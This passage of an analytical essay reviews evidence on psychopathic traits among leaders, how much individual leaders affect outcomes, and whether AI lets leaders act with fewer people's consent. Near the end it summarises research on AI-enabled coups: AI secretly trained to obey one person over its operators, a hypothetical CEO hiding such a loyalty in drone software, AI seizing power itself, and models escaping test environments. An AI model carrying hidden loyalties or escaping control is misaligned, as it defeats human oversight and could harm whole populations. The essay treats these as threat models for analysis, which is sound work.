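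Researchers also disagree about how much trouble psychopathic people cause at work. A review summarized in The Psychologist found only a very weak link between psychopathy and poor performance or misconduct, and an even weaker one among people in authority. But Iris Kranefeld found that teams did worse under leaders who were both mean and powerful, according to PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023). These findings may both be right if powerful people are harder to discipline. Their misconduct would then be less likely to appear in the records that researchers use, even if their teams suffered from it.

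### What a small correlation means at the top

With a correlation of 0.13, differences in psychopathic traits would account for less than 2 percent of the variation in how many leadership positions people hold. That is negligible for most purposes, but a small correlation can have a larger effect on the makeup of a tiny group at the top.

To see why, suppose that psychopathic traits and success in getting power both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.13 between them. People have strong traits if they are in the top 1 percent of the population, which puts the cutoff at 2.33 standard deviations above average. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people are within one of the average.) People with a degree of power that only one person in a million reaches are 4.75 standard deviations above average in getting power. Their expected level of psychopathic traits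 is therefore 0.13 × 4.75, or about 0.62 standard deviations above average. This puts about 4.2 percent of them over the cutoff, compared with 1 percent of the population.

The table shows the share of people with strong traits under three of the correlations above. For narcissism and coldheartedness, "strong" means the top 1 percent on that trait alone.

| Trait and its correlation with leadership | Everyone | One-in-1,000 level of power | One-in-a-million level of power |
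|---|---|---|---|
| Coldheartedness (0.05) | 1% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Psychopathy, total score (0.13) | 1% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Narcissism (0.16) | 1% | 3.2% | 5.6% |

So even if the average relationship is weak, strong psychopathic traits could be four times as common at the top as in the general population. Among ten such leaders, the chance that at least one had these traits would be 35 percent, compared with 10 percent for ten people picked at random. But about 96 percent of the leaders wouldn't have them, so the calculation gives no reason to suspect any particular leader. If callousness is what matters, the rate at the top is less than double the ordinary rate.

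These figures are illustrations, because nobody knows whether the relationship holds at such high levels of power. The people in the survey had mostly held modest positions, and running a local club may take different qualities from running OpenAI. The curved relationship that Landay and colleagues found concerns how well leaders perform, but if extreme traits also hold people back from promotion, the true rate is lower than 4.2 percent. The rate is probably higher where people get ahead by betraying one another, as under some dictatorships. Babiak's 3.9 percent is close to the figure in the table but doesn't confirm it, since most of the managers he studied were far below a one-in-a-million level of power.

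### Whether they seek power or power changes them

If leaders do have stronger dark traits than other people, it may be because people with these traits are more likely to seek and win power, or because power makes people more callous. Better selection would help only if the traits come first. If power changes people, even a well-chosen leader needs a limited term and someone who can overrule him.

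The best evidence that leaders have these traits before they gain power is about narcissism. In the analysis by Grijalva and colleagues, 12 of the 18 samples were of undergraduates. Narcissistic students were more likely to become leaders, with a correlation of 0.17, and few students have had enough power for it to change them. Grijalva and colleagues also describe a study of military school cadets in which narcissism predicted how well the cadets later developed as leaders.

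Palmen proposes that a need to dominate others draws psychopathic people to leadership. This fits the finding that people with dark traits tend to want power more. But she based her proposal on a comparison of earlier research, so it is a hypothesis for others to test.

WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* gives some evidence for the opposite explanation. It describes six chief executives whose companies had been involved in wrongdoing. All six had Machiavellian tendencies and two were strongly narcissistic, but the researchers found no sign of such behavior in their childhood or adolescence, and the tendencies seemed to appear only at work. When the executives took over, the companies already had weak internal controls, badly designed incentives and strong pressure on top managers to conform.

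That pattern suggests that the companies brought out the worst behavior in these executives, but there are other explanations. A badly run company may be more likely to hire a manipulative chief executive. Outsiders can also easily miss signs of manipulation in someone's youth, especially if he was good at it. With only six cases and no comparison group of honest executives, the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

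Among Babiak's managers, psychopathy scores were unrelated to rank (a correlation of 0.02). If psychopathic people rose faster, or if power made people more psychopathic, vice presidents should have scored higher than supervisors, so this is evidence against both explanations. It's weak evidence, because only nine managers had high scores, the companies had picked everyone in the sample as promising, and the checklist partly covers childhood behavior, which a promotion can't change.

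Power might also reveal callousness that was already there. Someone who fears his boss may behave well for 20 years and stop when he no longer has one. The researchers at Iowa State University and the University of Alabama think that people who harass or bully others often keep getting promoted because they are rarely punished and because their victims tend to change jobs rather than complain. A company can fix part of this without knowing anyone's personality, by protecting people who complain and asking those who resign why they are leaving.

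### Screening candidates

Brooks argues that companies should consider a candidate's character before skills. One difficulty is that personality questionnaires are easy to fake. A manipulative candidate who reads a statement such as "I don't mind hurting people to get what I want" knows which answer will get him the job. In *Problem personalities in the workplace*, Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues describe a screening tool they developed, which includes a scale meant to catch people who describe themselves too favorably. The scale might still miss a careful liar who admits to a few harmless faults.

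Althaus and Baumann therefore proposed that researchers develop measures of malevolence that people can't manipulate. Such a test would have to rely on something a candidate can't easily control, such as his physical reactions to pictures of people in pain. Even a very good test would make a lot of mistakes, though, because strong psychopathic traits are rare.

Suppose 1,000 people are candidates for powerful jobs, and ten of them (1 percent) have strong psychopathic traits. Suppose also that a test detects 90 percent of people with the traits and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag nine of the ten, but also about 50 of the other 990. About 85 percent of the roughly 59 people it flagged would not have the traits.

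The same test could still be very useful to a board, which only needs a candidate who probably isn't a psychopath. If the board rejected all 59, about 941 people would remain, and only one of them would have strong traits. The risk of picking such a person at random would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. But about 50 suitable people would lose their chance at the job.

That would be hard to defend for ordinary jobs, but easier for the few people who can release a dangerous model, since a bad choice could hurt millions of people and a rejected candidate can usually find other well-paid work. Some employers already accept this trade. Babiak and colleagues note that organizations are often reluctant to test for mental disorders, partly for fear of lawsuits, but make exceptions for police officers, firefighters and nuclear plant operators.

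A second test that was just as accurate would reduce the number of mistakes if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Among the 59, it would flag about eight of the nine people with strong traits and only two or three of the other 50. But two tests often make the same mistakes. A candidate who charms one interviewer will probably charm the next, and an innocent person who comes across as cold may do so both times.

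The calculation also assumes that the test works as well on the most dangerous people as on anyone else. *Reimagining malevolence* points out that existing measures identify the most visibly harmful people, and that many of these measures treat impulsivity as a key feature of psychopathy. If the ten people in the example were all patient and self-controlled, the test might detect only three of them. Seven dangerous candidates would then remain among about 947, and the test would have cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. A board that trusted such a test might also watch its new chief executive less closely, which could leave it worse off than it would be without a test.

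Karen Landay, who led the review of 92 samples, recommends that companies also gather feedback from a candidate's bosses, colleagues and subordinates, because fooling all of them for years is harder than fooling one interviewer for an hour. But many of the companies that Babiak studied already collected such feedback. Although the managers usually chose who would rate them, those with high psychopathy scores still got poor ratings for teamwork. Their companies invited them to the management program anyway, so a better test would not have helped much.

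One reason may be that acting on a warning can be expensive. Two of the high scorers were disciplined and put on probation while Babiak was collecting his data, and both took legal action against their employers. Feedback would be more useful if the directors chose whom to ask, included former employees, and had to explain in writing any decision to appoint someone with bad reports.

Nobody can screen out a founder who already controls the company. A board might test a successor to Altman, but Zuckerberg controls Meta and has no reason to submit to a test he might fail. Compulsory screening of politicians would create a new danger, because whoever ran the test could use it to keep opponents off the ballot, and the people most eager to run it might be those it was meant to exclude.

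### Choosing leaders by lot

Another approach is to choose leaders partly by lot, because a candidate's charm can't affect a random draw. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot but elected its generals, who needed particular skills. Venice chose its doge, the head of state, through alternating rounds of lots and votes from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. This made it harder for a powerful family to arrange the result in advance.

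Whether a lottery helps depends on where a manipulative person has his advantage. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and one of them has strong psychopathic traits. In an ordinary competition, his charm makes him four times as likely to win as any other candidate, so his chance is 4 in 103, or about 4 percent. In a lottery among all the applicants, it is 1 percent. But an incompetent applicant would be as likely to win the lottery as a brilliant one, which is a serious drawback if the job is running a frontier AI company.

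A mixed system would first choose a shortlist of ten and then draw the winner from it. This keeps out incompetent candidates but may not keep out manipulative ones. If the shortlist depends on interviews and charm makes our candidate four times as likely to get on it, he has about a 39 percent chance of making the shortlist and then a one in ten chance of winning the draw. His overall chance is about 4 percent, the same as without the lottery. If the shortlist depends on past results, where charm doesn't help, he has a 10 percent chance of making it and a 1 percent chance of getting the job.

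In Babiak's ratings, managers with high psychopathy scores did well on communication and strategic thinking but badly on management and performance appraisals. Shortlisting candidates on their appraisals and how they had treated their staff might therefore reduce such a candidate's chance to below 1 percent. Shortlisting them on vision and good presentations would raise it.

Lotteries also can't correct a pool of applicants that contains too many people who crave power, unless the organizers invite people who wouldn't have applied. They don't stop power from changing the winner. And a leader who is chosen by chance and can't serve again has less reason to please the people who might otherwise have reappointed him.

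Shareholders are unlikely to let a lottery choose the head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be easier to use one to choose the people who advise or oversee that leader. For example, if OpenAI drew the members of its Safety Advisory Group by lot from a board-approved list of qualified people, the chief executive could no longer fill the group with people likely to agree with him.

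## How much outcomes depend on the individual leader

Keeping callous or incompetent people out of power matters most if leaders make a large difference to outcomes. Researchers have tried to measure this difference, called the leader effect, for presidents, kings, mayors, chief executives and sports coaches. They have mostly studied economic growth, profits and games won, and nobody has done a comparable study of safety at AI companies.

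### Why a leader's record can mislead

Comparing results under different leaders is the obvious way to measure their influence, but it can suggest that leaders matter even when they don't. Suppose a company has had ten chief executives, who each served four years, and its yearly profits vary purely by chance. Average profits will still differ between the ten, because good and bad luck rarely cancel out in four years. On average, those differences would account for about 23 percent of the yearly variation in profits.

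Trends make the problem worse. Good years often follow good years, so a leader who takes over at the start of a boom may get credit for all of it.

Organizations also replace leaders because of results. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites evidence that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. Terrible years are unusual, so if a country replaces its leader after one, the next year will probably be better whoever takes over, and the new leader will seem to have caused the recovery.

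Researchers have dealt with this in two main ways. Some look for changes of leader that happened for reasons unrelated to results, and others calculate how much results would differ between leaders by chance alone.

### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on economic growth. Their data covered 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and included 57 such deaths they could use. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

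Growth in these countries varied a lot from year to year, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points, so Jones and Olken asked whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally would. They squared the changes, so that rises and falls both counted, and divided them by the size they would expect from chance. The average ratio was 1.31, compared with the 1 they would expect if leaders made no difference.

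In their model, the expected ratio is 1 + 5θ²/σ², where 5 is the number of years in each average, σ is the yearly variation in growth (six percentage points), and θ is how much a leader one standard deviation better than average adds to annual growth. A ratio of 1.31 gives a θ of about 1.5 percentage points. That is a large effect, since a country that grew 1.5 points faster for ten years would end up about 16 percent richer than it otherwise would have been.

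China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and by 5.9 percent a year after he died. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash. In many other countries, growth hardly changed. Across all 57 deaths, the average change was close to zero, as we would expect if some countries had lost good leaders and others had lost bad ones. Jones and Olken repeated the analysis using dates five and six years before the deaths and found nothing unusual.

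The evidence is good but not overwhelming. Chance alone would produce a ratio as high as 1.31 about 6 percent of the time. A second test ranked each change against other periods in the same country, and chance would produce a result as strong as the one found about 2 percent of the time.

The effect came mainly from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a leader one standard deviation better than average added 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. The study detected no effect among 22 democratic leaders, but with a sample that small it could have missed a moderate effect. Autocrats seemed to matter most in countries without political parties, but that result is based on nine deaths.

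*Hit or Miss?* (2009), a later paper by the same two economists, compares assassination attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader are unusual, so comparing them with peaceful countries would be misleading. But the difference between a successful attempt and a failed one is often a matter of inches or minutes. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off near where he had been speaking.

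Jones and Olken's "Hit or Miss?" identifies 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. After an autocrat's assassination, a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than after a failed attempt. The effects on war were less clear, although a leader's death seemed to make some small conflicts worse. The study is useful because it covers outcomes other than growth, but it can't separate the effect of losing a particular leader from the shock of an assassination.

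### Educated leaders

*Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) extended the study of deaths in office back to 1875 and found that growth fell more when a country unexpectedly lost an educated leader. According to *Leadership or luck* (Berry and Fowler, 2021), growth rose when a better-educated leader replaced a less educated one and fell when the reverse happened.

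*What Good Is a College Degree?* (Carnes and Lupu, 2016) re-examined the question and found that leaders with degrees did about as well as leaders without them on several measures. The earlier evidence therefore may not show that ignorance at the top does a lot of damage. A degree in law or history also wouldn't teach a minister much about AI.

In Besley and colleagues' data, annual growth was on average 0.2 points lower in the five years after an unexpected change of leader. If sudden deaths only replaced one randomly chosen leader with another, growth should have risen as often as it fell. The likely explanation, as Berry and Fowler point out, is that a sudden death also disrupts the government, which is a problem for all studies of sudden deaths. Some of the change that Jones and Olken attribute to leaders could therefore come from disruption, but probably not most of it, because their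 results were only somewhat weaker when they skipped the first year or two after each death.

### Monarchs and inbreeding

A death removes one leader at random, but somebody still chooses the next one. Hereditary monarchy avoids this problem because the crown usually passes to the heir, whether or not he would rule well. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer) uses data on 339 monarchs in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800.

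Ottinger and Voigtländer measured monarchs' ability with ratings of their mental capacity that the historian Frederick Adams Woods had compiled from reference books in the early 20th century. Woods may have rated a king poorly because his country did badly. So they also used how closely related the king's parents were, which had affected his ability before he ever ruled.

European royal families intermarried for centuries without knowing that this harmed their children. Carlos II of Spain is an extreme case. His parents were uncle and niece, and their ancestors had also married relatives, so he was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister.

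A monarch who was one standard deviation more inbred scored about 0.29 standard deviations lower on ability, and his state lost about 4.7 percent of its territory during his reign, relative to other reigns in the same state. If inbreeding affected territory only through ability, we can divide 4.7 by 0.29 to estimate that a monarch one standard deviation more able gained about 16 percent more territory. By the same method, the urban population under his rule was 14 percent larger. Able monarchs fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles.

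The calculation would be wrong if inbreeding were connected to a state's fortunes in some other way. For example, a royal family in trouble might marry its cousins for support, and the next king would then be both more inbred and in charge of a weaker state. To deal with this, Ottinger and Voigtländer looked separately at inbreeding from marriages before the parents' generation, which the parents mostly couldn't have known about, and found similar results.

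They also found that a monarch's ability stopped mattering when a parliament or another institution substantially limited his power. One standard deviation of ability added about 14 percent to territory among monarchs without such limits, but had roughly zero effect among monarchs with them. In England, for example, monarchs' ability was linked to how well the country did before 1600 but not afterwards. The estimate for limited monarchs is imprecise, but comparing inbreeding directly with changes in territory leads to the same conclusion.

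About three-quarters of the effect of inbreeding seemed to come through mental ability, and much less through traits such as emotional stability. This doesn't mean a ruler's intelligence matters more than his character, because inbreeding may have damaged monarchs' intelligence more than their character, and the study has no measure of callousness.

### Shuffling the leaders

Deaths in office are rare, and most organizations don't have kings. Berry and Fowler developed a test that needs only a list of who was in charge and when, along with a yearly measure of results. It has four steps:

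1. Calculate how much of the variation in results the leaders' terms seem to explain.
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, company or team, while keeping the length of each leader's term the same.
3. Calculate how much of the variation the shuffled terms seem to explain.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often the false terms fit better than the real ones.

Suppose a country's economy grows by 5, 4 and 1 percent in three successive years, with Anna in charge for the first two and Boris for the third. Growth is similar in Anna's two years, so the real terms explain 94 percent of the variation. If we pretend that Boris ruled for the first year and Anna for the last two, the false terms still explain 48 percent. Because false terms can seem to explain a lot, the test is whether the real terms explain more.

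Two leaders are too few for the test to show anything, because the real order would fit the data better than the swapped one half the time by chance. With hundreds of leaders, the real order would rarely fit better than nearly all of the shuffled ones by chance. The test shuffles whole terms instead of single years because growth and profits follow trends, which make neighboring years similar. Shuffling single years would make the real terms look special even if leaders had no effect.

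The table gives some of the results. The last column is Berry and Fowler's estimate of how much of the variation over time within a country, city, company or team comes from differences between leaders. This estimate is often much larger than the gap between the real and shuffled figures, because real differences between leaders make the shuffled terms fit better too.

| Leaders and outcome | Real terms explain | Shuffled terms explain | Shuffles that fit better | Leader effect |
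|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% | 24% |
| Leaders of autocracies, economic growth | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 23% |
| Leaders of democracies, economic growth | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% | 0% |
| US governors, property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 3.8% | 18% |
| US mayors, employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 42.9% | 7% |
| US chief executives, return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41.1% | 0% |
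| Football coaches (NFL), games won | 35.0% | 31.8% | 1.5% | 21% |
| Basketball coaches (NBA), games won | 41.5% | 31.5% | Under 0.1% | 30% |

A simple comparison can be badly misleading, as the result for mayors shows. False terms explain as much of the variation in employment as mayors' actual terms, which seem to explain 61 percent, so the 7 percent in the last column could easily be due to chance.

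For national leaders, the test's results closely match those of Jones and Olken's study. A leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The effect again disappears in countries that were always democracies, but it is clear in countries that had switched between democracy and autocracy.

Governors had no detectable effect on income or employment in their states. They seemed to affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime, and party differences didn't explain these effects. A governor has more control over the state budget than over the state's economy, so leaders may matter most for the outcomes they control directly.

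Berry and Fowler found that the test can still go wrong when organizations dismiss leaders for bad results that weren't their fault, but that the effect is small. They simulated leaders who had no effect on outcomes but lost their jobs after bad years as often as real leaders do. The test wrongly found a leader effect in 3 to 8.5 percent of the simulations, and the ideal figure was 5 percent.

### Whether autocrats matter more

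*Leader Value Added*, by Easterly and Pennings, estimates how much each leader contributed to growth and finds that few made a statistically significant difference. Leaders of autocracies were no more likely to make one than leaders of democracies. According to Berry and Fowler, the paper also found that differences between leaders were at least as large in democracies as in autocracies. Growth varies more in autocracies, but on this account the extra variation doesn't come from the leaders.

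Their first finding is compatible with a large leader effect overall. Suppose that leaders' true effects on annual growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in Jones and Olken's study, and that chance adds variation with a standard deviation of six points each year. Over five years, the standard deviation due to chance in a leader's average is about 2.7 points (6 divided by the square root of 5). Leaders would account for only about 24 percent of the variance in five-year averages, and only 56 percent even after 20 years. So leaders can matter a lot in general even if we can't tell which ones were good. Easterly and Pennings call a leader's average growth rate "largely useless" as a measure of what he contributed.

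The same is true in sports. Berry and Fowler simulated a football league in which all coaches were equally good. In 62 percent of the simulations, at least one coach had a first season as good as the best first season in the real league's history. Using only the first four seasons of real coaches, they couldn't show that any coach was better than average.

The disagreement about autocracies is harder to resolve. Jones and Olken find larger effects where leaders have more power, and so do Berry and Fowler, but the two studies cover overlapping periods and many of the same countries, so they aren't fully independent. The study of monarchs is better corroboration because it covers different centuries and measures the monarchs' ability separately from their results. It seems more likely than not that constraints reduce the leader effect, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

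It is also unclear why the effect would be smaller in democracies. Checks may stop bad leaders from doing what they want, or elections may produce leaders of similar quality. If the second explanation is right, a democracy that elected someone much worse than usual might have little protection.

### Chief executives

Researchers have argued for years about whether chief executives matter. Many studies estimate how much of the variation in profits is due to the industry, the company and the chief executive, and they usually attribute a large part to the chief executive. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of this apparent effect was due to chance, because chief executives would seem to differ even if their profits were random. He proposed running the same analysis on randomly generated profits to see how large an effect appears.

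Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that Fitza had overstated the role of chance. They used a multilevel model, which reduces the estimated effects of chief executives with short records, and still found an effect much larger than chance would produce. Fitza answered that the effect was mostly due to chance.

Berry and Fowler think Fitza's correction doesn't go far enough, because random profits lack the trends that real profits have. They applied their own test to nearly 600 large American companies and nine outcomes, including investment, debt and return on assets. They found a statistically significant effect only on the amount of cash companies held. With nine independent tests, there is a 37 percent chance of at least one such result even if chief executives make no difference.

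This doesn't prove that chief executives are unimportant. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, their test usually detected leader effects that accounted for at least 15 percent of the variation, but often missed effects of about 5 percent. Boards may also hire people who are about equally good. In that case the choice between two finalists would hardly matter, but handing the company to a random person could still be a disaster.

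*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) examined what happened to Danish companies while their chief executives were in the hospital. Profitability fell, and the absence of other senior executives didn't have a similar effect.

The Danish hospital study is compatible with Berry and Fowler's result. It shows that companies do worse without their chief executive, but not how much worse they would do under a different one, which is what matters for the charge against AI leaders. A company may need a chief executive even if either of two qualified people would do the job about equally well. Most Danish companies are also small, and a small company has fewer people who can take over.

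Chief executives may still matter more at some companies than at others. Ottinger and Voigtländer cite Clark, Murphy and Singer (2014), who found that chief executives mattered less when a company had a well-defined governance structure. That fits the results for autocrats and monarchs. It also suggests that the average leader effect across 600 companies may not apply to a company controlled by its founder.

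### A simple model of discretion

A short formula helps explain why constraints matter:

outcome = discretion × leader quality + other causes

Jones and Olken's growth model has the same form. "Quality" here means whatever makes a leader's decisions better or worse, including character and knowledge. Discretion is how much that quality affects the outcome. Other causes include luck, the economy and pressure from rivals, such as the race model's incentive to cut safety.

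Suppose leader quality has a standard deviation of 1, other causes have a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the outcome is then discretion² + 4. If discretion is 1, the leader accounts for 1 of the 5 units of variance, or 20 percent. If discretion is 0.5, the leader's share falls to 0.25 of 4.25 units, or about 6 percent.

| Discretion | Leader's share of the variance | Gain from a leader one standard deviation above average |
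|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |

Halving discretion from 1 to 0.5 cuts the leader's share by more than two-thirds, to 6 percent. Berry and Fowler's test could easily miss a share that small, even though the leader can still do half as much good or harm as one with full discretion.

Halving a leader's discretion also halves the benefit of having a good one. Jones and Olken make this point about democracy, which might have prevented Machel's disastrous policies in Mozambique but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China. A veto can be better than a general reduction in discretion. A board that can stop a launch but not order one can block a reckless chief executive without interfering with a careful one who wants to wait.

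A low leader share can also be misleading. Suppose the leader accounts for 6 percent of the variance at each of two companies. At the first, discretion is 0.5 and leaders vary as much as in the example above. At the second, discretion is 1, but the board has always chosen similar people, so the standard deviation of their quality is only 0.5. If both then appoint someone whose quality is 3 points below average, the first company loses 1.5 points and the second loses 3. The second company had been stable because of whom its board selected, and it has no other protection against a bad leader.

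The model treats discretion as fixed, but leaders can increase their own. A chief executive who wants power may fill an advisory group with allies or push out directors who disagree with him. Suppose a good leader accepts a discretion of 0.5 and a bad one raises it to 1. A leader one standard deviation above average then adds 0.5 to the outcome, while a leader one standard deviation below average subtracts 1. Leaders would then do more harm than good on average, even if good and bad ones were equally common.

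### What carries over to AI companies

The finding that constraints reduce the leader effect probably applies to companies too. Whether a leader runs a country or a company, his mistakes and motives affect the result more directly if nobody can overrule him. Zuckerberg's personal qualities should therefore matter more at Meta than a chief executive's do at a company whose shareholders could dismiss him.

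The weak results for chief executives apply less well to AI companies. Berry and Fowler studied large, established American companies, where boards usually choose from a pool of experienced managers. The founders who run several of the leading AI companies weren't chosen this way, so they may differ from one another more than ordinary chief executives do. That would increase the leader's effect on outcomes, although competition could reduce it.

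Growth and profit are also poor measures of safety, since a chief executive who has no effect on profits could still greatly affect the risk to everyone else. The results for governors suggest looking instead at decisions that leaders control directly, such as whether to report an accident.

Disasters are the hardest outcome to study because they are rare. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but warned that wars may be too infrequent for their method to detect an effect. AI catastrophes would be much rarer than wars.

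An average can hide this kind of danger. Suppose half of all AI leaders are careful and have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, while the other half are careless and have a 3 percent chance. Replacing a careless leader with a careful one would prevent two-thirds of the expected disasters at that company. But differences between leaders would account for only about 0.5 percent of the yearly variation in whether a disaster happens, because most years pass without one under either kind of leader. A researcher who looked only at that figure might conclude that leaders hardly matter.

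Collecting enough data would also take far too long. At an average risk of 2 percent a year each, five companies would have about ten disasters in a century. Researchers could instead study near misses, such as models that escape their test environments, but they would have to rely on companies to report them. A careful company might report more near misses than a careless one because it looks for problems.

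These companies have also changed leaders too rarely to allow before-and-after comparisons. Amodei and Zuckerberg have run Anthropic and Meta, respectively, since the companies were founded. OpenAI replaced Altman in November 2023, but its two interim chief executives served less than a week in total. Statistics therefore can't settle how different OpenAI would be under another leader, and any estimate relies on judgment about particular decisions.

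Discretion at AI companies may also be changing. A chief executive today needs engineers to train an AI model and managers to carry out his plans, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems took over enough of this work to raise his discretion from 1 to 2, the share of the variance he accounts for in the model above would rise from 20 to 50 percent without any change in him.

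## Whether AI lets leaders act with fewer people's consent

Presidents depend on soldiers and officials much as chief executives depend on engineers and managers. Enough of these people have to go along with a decision for it to be carried out, even if they don't like it. Any of them can refuse an order, carry it out slowly, tell a journalist about it or resign. If AI did their work, a leader might no longer need their consent.

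### The Kapp Putsch

In March 1920, about 5,000 rebel troops marched into Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, declared himself chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled. Workers then began a general strike that stopped trains and cut off power. Most senior civil servants refused to work for Kapp, and the central bank wouldn't give him money without proper authorization. He gave up after four days.

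The refusal worked because too many officials refused at once for Kapp to replace them. Subordinates don't always defend the right side, though. Before the elected government fled, most of its generals had declined to use their troops against the rebels.

Today's AI could have drafted Kapp's decrees and handled much of the ministries' paperwork, but it couldn't have driven the trains. A ruler who also wanted to do without workers and soldiers would need capable robots and autonomous weapons.

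A single leak can ruin a secret plan. Suppose a plan needs 50 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, that chance rises to 77 percent. Real plotters do better than this because they recruit people they trust, but a plotter who needs only five people can be choosier.

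### The argument about AI-enabled coups

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group or even one person seize power, including in established democracies. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

They argue that AI could replace the people even dictators have always relied on. AI systems could also be loyal to one person in a way that an army rarely is. A president might openly insist that military AI obey him personally. A company head might secretly train a model to serve her, then sell it to a government that doesn't know. A few people might also have the most capable AI before anyone else, which would let them plan, hack or design weapons while others had no comparable help.

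Suppose that Carla, the ruthless chief executive, supplies the software that controls an army's drones. The officers test it, and it follows their orders. But if she has secretly designed it to obey her over them, the army could lose control of its drones whenever she chooses, without any soldier agreeing to help her.

Davidson and colleagues make a good case that such AI would remove an old limit on rulers that present laws and institutions rely on. But they assume the AI will exist, and they focus on systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons development. Carla's plan also requires that she can reliably train a loyalty into the AI, that testers don't find it, and that nobody else has AI good enough to stop her. Nobody has shown that all of this is possible.

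In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it at the same time, so the attempt might hand power to the AI instead. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) similarly argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. A regime can imprison a disloyal official but not a disloyal AI agent, and automation may leave it with many unemployed, angry citizens.

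These are reasons for a well-informed dictator to hesitate, though they are weaker if his AI is reliably obedient. An ignorant or reckless dictator might go ahead anyway.

Even a leader who isn't attempting a coup can benefit from needing fewer people. A chief executive can more easily hide a failed safety test if three people know about it than if 30 do. Automating enough of the testing to shrink that group requires much less of AI than replacing an army does, and AI companies are already automating some of this work.

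### How much of the work AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. In September Anthropic published a broader measure, which rates its research and development on a scale from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where AI works without any human. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

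The share of work at level 4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, where Claude does at least large pieces of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic produced these figures about itself from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company concedes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

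METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, also found that people are still in charge at Anthropic. It examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff for 11 weeks. Staff said they used AI mainly as an assistant, not as a replacement for researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the speedup. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

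Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may well be right, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgment.

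The 26 percent figure doesn't mean that Amodei needs the agreement of a quarter fewer people. Suppose 1,000 people build a model, and AI takes over the work of 900. The other 100 choose the experiments, approve the code and control who can use the model. Each is hard to replace, so if ten of them refused, a project might stop. But a leader would have to win over or deceive 100 people instead of 1,000, and there would be fewer witnesses.

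Those 100 people would matter as long as AI lacked their judgment. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 percent of the time, so it was no substitute for a researcher who was working well.

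Automation can also weaken consent by reducing contact between colleagues. One Anthropic employee said that colleagues used to ask each other for small favors, which created "a little mutual awareness", but now ask Claude. People who know less about each other's work are less likely to notice something wrong, or to discover that a colleague is worried too. The officials who defied Kapp, by contrast, knew that others were doing the same.

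There is also some evidence that a few people get the best AI first. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind Anthropic's speedup include three that it finished training between July and October and had not released. This is still far from the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe, since many employees could use these models, and it would be more worrying if only Amodei and a few allies could use them.

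### What employees have said

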